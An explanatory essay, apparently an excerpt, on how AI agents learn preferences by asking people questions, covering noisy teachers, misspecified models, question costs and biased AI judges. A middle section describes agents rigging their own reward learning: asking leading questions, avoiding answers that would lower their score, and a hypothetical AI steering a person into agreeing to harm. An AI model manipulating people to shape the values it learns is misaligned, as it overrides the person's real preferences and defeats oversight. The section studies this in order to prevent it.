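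Suppose the agent knows that hotel A is better than hotel B but not whether the difference in utility is 1 or 3. A perfectly rational teacher picks A every time either way, so the agent can't learn the size of the difference from her answers. A teacher with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. After enough answers, the agent can infer the difference from how often she mistakenly picks B.

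A decision can depend on how much more a person values one thing than another, even when the order is clear. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a program recommends conferences to a student who values papers on applications at 8, on benchmarks at 5 and on theory at 1. One conference has 80% applications and 20% theory, which averages 6.6. Another has 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, which averages 5.6. If the student valued applications at only 6, the ranking of the three kinds of paper would stay the same, but the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, so the second conference would be better.

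Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers, with rationality β between 0 and 4, who compared restaurants described by three features. Their algorithm queried the teacher with the largest expected reduction in error. It learned more accurately than an algorithm that always queried the most rational teacher. It queried highly rational teachers first to learn quickly which option was better, then noisier ones to learn by how much.

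This advantage depends on what the agent can ask. In both studies, the algorithm chose the teacher but got its comparisons at random. If an agent can attach a price to an option, as the booking agent does, it can use binary search to find the size of a reliable person's preference, without needing her to make mistakes. Amin and Singh use gambles to do the same without money.

Freedman and colleagues also let the agent decide when to ask, since every question in their setting replaces a recommendation. Over 20 simulated versions of the conference problem, an agent that planned when and whom to ask earned more than agents that explored for a fixed period and then stopped learning. But the fixed-period agents had to ask a professor with β = 0.01, who picks the better of two papers worth 8 and 1 only 51.7% of the time. An agent that planned when to ask but got a random professor typically failed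 to find the best conference, though two of the three professors were close to useless. The results show that an agent should avoid bad sources, but they provide less evidence about how to choose among reasonably good ones.

The agent also needs to know β. A teacher's answers depend only on β times the difference in utility, so someone with β = 2 and mild preferences gives the same answers as someone with β = 1 and preferences twice as strong. Barnett and colleagues assume that the agent knows β in advance. Freedman and colleagues describe a way to estimate it from answers.

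Both studies assume that the teachers want the same thing. Suppose instead that the traveller would pay $600 to avoid a layover, her employer would pay $200, and the agent pools equal numbers of answers from each. At every price between $200 and $600, about half the answers are yes, as if they came from one very indecisive person with a threshold near $400. If the agent judges the employer's answers to be more informative and mostly asks the employer, its estimate moves towards $200, even though the traveller hasn't changed her mind.

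Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe methods that choose the comparison and the annotator together and allow for a person being more reliable on some subjects than on others. Choosing questions can't settle what to estimate, and as Liu, Shi and Sun also point out, somebody has to decide whether that is, for example, an average preference, a separate one for each group or a personal one for each user.

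### More answers and more confidence in the wrong number

Suppose the traveller's threshold is $520 and she wavers with s = $50. On one question in five, though, she says yes whatever the price because she feels awkward about refusing. Her chance of saying yes to a surcharge of x is

P(yes) = 0.2 + 0.8 / (1 + e^((x − 520)/50))

The agent uses the ordinary logistic model, which has no term for politeness, so it looks for the price she accepts half the time and takes that as her threshold. With the polite answers included, this price is about $546.

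| Answers near the estimate | Average estimate | Agent's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $546 | $506 to $585 |
| 100 | $546 | $526 to $565 |
| 1,000 | $546 | $539 to $552 |
| 10,000 | $546 | $544 to $548 |

The interval typically still includes the true threshold after 25 answers but typically excludes it after 100, and further questions only make the agent more confident in the wrong value.

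Random questions would give a worse estimate but a better chance of noticing the mistake. An agent that fitted the same model to surcharges spread over the whole range would estimate about $621, because it would count the polite answers at every high price. But its data would also show the traveller accepting one in five surcharges near $1,000, where the fitted model predicts about one in 2,000. The adaptive agent has no reason to ask about $1,000, so it never sees this evidence against its model.

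One remedy is to ask a few questions whose answers the model predicts with high confidence. If the agent asks about $1,000 ten separate times, it has an 89% chance of getting at least one yes. It can then add a politeness rate to the model and estimate both numbers. These checks score badly on information gain because that measure assumes the model of the answers is correct.

Even so, the agent has to assume that she wouldn't pay $1,000 on one trip in five, because her answers alone can't establish that. *Reward learning summary* describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is what she values and p is how she turns her values into behaviour. Once an agent knows everything she would do, watching her gives it no further evidence about which pair is right. For example, someone who always picks what she likes behaves exactly like someone with the opposite tastes who always picks what she dislikes.

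### Questions that produce convenient answers

The agent may have an incentive to elicit a wrong answer. Suppose its score depends on how well its bookings satisfy the preferences it has learned. Layovers are cheap and easy to book, so the agent scores higher if it concludes that the traveller doesn't mind them. It could gain by asking "You don't mind a short stop, do you?" instead of a neutral question.

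Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, set a condition to rule this out. Let h be everything that has happened so far, h_n a complete history, and π the agent's policy, including which questions it asks. A learning process is unriggable if

Σ P(h_n | h, π) · E(R | h_n)

is the same for every π. Here E(R | h_n) is the reward function the agent would end up with after that history, averaged over any remaining uncertainty. The agent's choice of questions can affect how much it learns, but it can't change what it expects to conclude on average.

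In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. The researchers simulate this with a robot on a small grid. The robot gets 10 points for reaching some money if its goal is banking, or 1 point for reaching a stethoscope if its goal is medicine, and it loses 0.1 points with each move. It adopts the first answer it hears from either parent, but the researchers treat the mother's answer as correct. If it asks neither parent, it weights the two goals equally.

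| Parents' answers | What the robot does | Score by its own measure | Correct score | Score of a robot that learns what the mother would say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

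In the first two rows, the robot already knows what its parents will say. In the first, it still wastes moves asking, because banking becomes its official goal only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would replace a mixed goal with one that earns it less. Good's theorem doesn't rule out either behavior, because hearing the answer changes what the robot's actions are worth to it.

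The process in the last row is unriggable, since the robot expects a fifty-fifty result whichever parent it asks. The robot still asks the father because he is closer, and does badly when the mother would have disagreed. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's policy can't change, and the agent's conclusions are its beliefs about those facts.

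Commenters on *Reward function learning* debated whether ordinary Bayesian updating already solves the problem. One proposed that the AI should ask whichever question has the greatest value of information. The reply was that the AI might then look for a series of questions that ended with a person agreeing to be lobotomised and drugged into permanent pleasure. The proposer answered that a predictable answer has no information value, and that a Bayesian can't expect any series of questions to move its beliefs in a particular direction on average. Armstrong replied that this was exactly his definition of unriggable. He thought the danger came from programming the AI to treat a person's answer as permission, so that it seeks the answer even when it already knows what she will say.

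A leading question doesn't change a Bayesian agent's belief on average, provided the agent knows how the question affects people's answers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the traveller would like a more expensive seat, and a leading question gets a yes from 95% of people who would like the seat and 85% of those who wouldn't. The agent raises its belief to 53% after a yes and lowers it to 25% after a no. It expects to hear yes 90% of the time, so its average belief afterwards is still 50%. If it took every answer at face value, its average belief would rise to 90%.

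But suppose hearing the question changes what people want, so that 90% of them really would like the seat afterward. A Bayesian agent can predict this correctly and ask the question for that reason. According to a comment in *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, the person's values must not be causally downstream of the AI's actions. So Bayesian updating is enough for preferences that exist before the question, but not for preferences constructed in response to it.

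The commenter who favoured Bayesian updating suggested building the AI so that it doesn't predict how its questions affect people. That would prevent it from planning to manipulate them. An agent trained by trial and error could still learn to ask leading questions if they raised its score, even without predicting their effect on people.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual goal instead. An agent told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If the goal is the reward that would have been written had nobody turned the agent on, writing in the envelope achieves nothing. For the traveller, the target could be how she would have answered a neutral list of questions. The agent could still adapt its questions to her answers, but it would have to treat those answers as evidence about that target.

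This leaves much of the difficulty to the designer, who has to define the neutral questions in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say any process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. In his post, Armstrong suggests that a little rigging may be acceptable in exchange for other benefits. He also warns that learning what a person wants and then doing the opposite is uninfluenceable too.

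### When a question costs a thousand records

Even a perfect answer may not be worth its cost. If a question costs 1,000 times as much as a passive record, the agent has to learn as much from the answer as it would from 1,000 records. Whether it does depends on how precise the agent needs to be. The table assumes noise-free answers about the traveller's threshold and counts each random surcharge the traveller accepts or refuses as one record.

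| Precision | Random records needed | Questions needed | Cost of the questions, in records |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2,047 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 12.5 cents | 16,383 | 13 | 13,000 |
| 1 cent | 204,799 | 17 | 17,000 |

At a precision of $1, passive data costs about a fifth as much as asking, even though the agent needs 200 times as many records. Asking becomes cheaper only at a precision of about 12.5 cents, which is finer than any booking requires.

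When answers are noisy, passive data is more often the better choice. The earlier fivefold saving for a traveller with s = $50 means a question replaces about five records, so a question priced at 1,000 times as much as a record costs about 200 times too much. When no hypothesis fits perfectly, the largest worst-case saving is about 1/η, where η is the best hypothesis's error rate, ignoring constants and smaller terms. A question could be worth that price only if the best hypothesis were wrong less than about 0.1% of the time.

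An agent may also score higher by not asking. Freedman and colleagues simulated a vaccine trial in which the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests with different costs. An algorithm that vaccinated people at random and never tested anyone scored slightly higher than the one that chose its tests, probably because testing was expensive. But it never found out which vaccine worked best, and that would matter a great deal to everyone vaccinated after the trial.

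The comparison changes if the records alone can't identify the right explanation. Suppose 1,000 bookings narrow 1,024 possible explanations of the traveller's choices to two that predict the same bookings. More records can't distinguish between these two, so we ask the traveller one question that does. If a question costs as much as 1,000 records, using both sources costs as much as 2,000 records, while finding the explanation with ten questions alone costs as much as 10,000.

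Passive data can also make each question more useful by showing the agent where to start. If records from similar travellers put the first question within $60 of her threshold, its answer provides 71% of the maximum information, compared with 7% at $200 away. Tamkin and colleagues' finding that only pretrained models gained from choosing their own examples may reflect a similar benefit, since those models had already learned which features to distinguish. The records must be relevant, though, and the agent may need to ask an unusual traveller extra questions to correct what it learned from everyone else.

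Cheap data can also be biased. Liu and colleagues report that AI judges, which are increasingly used in place of human annotators, can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. Suppose an AI judge that imitates the traveller always puts her threshold $15 too high. Collecting more of its labels will never remove that error, but about 44 well-placed questions to her give a standard error of $15 without the judge.

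If that were the only threshold to learn, correcting the judge would take as many questions as ignoring it. But suppose she has a different threshold on each of 50 routes and the judge is $15 too high on all of them. Measuring every threshold to a standard error of $5 without the judge would take 20,000 questions. If the agent knows that the bias is the same on every route, and has enough AI labels to make their random errors negligible, it can measure the bias to the same precision with 400 questions and correct the judge's estimates for all 50 routes.
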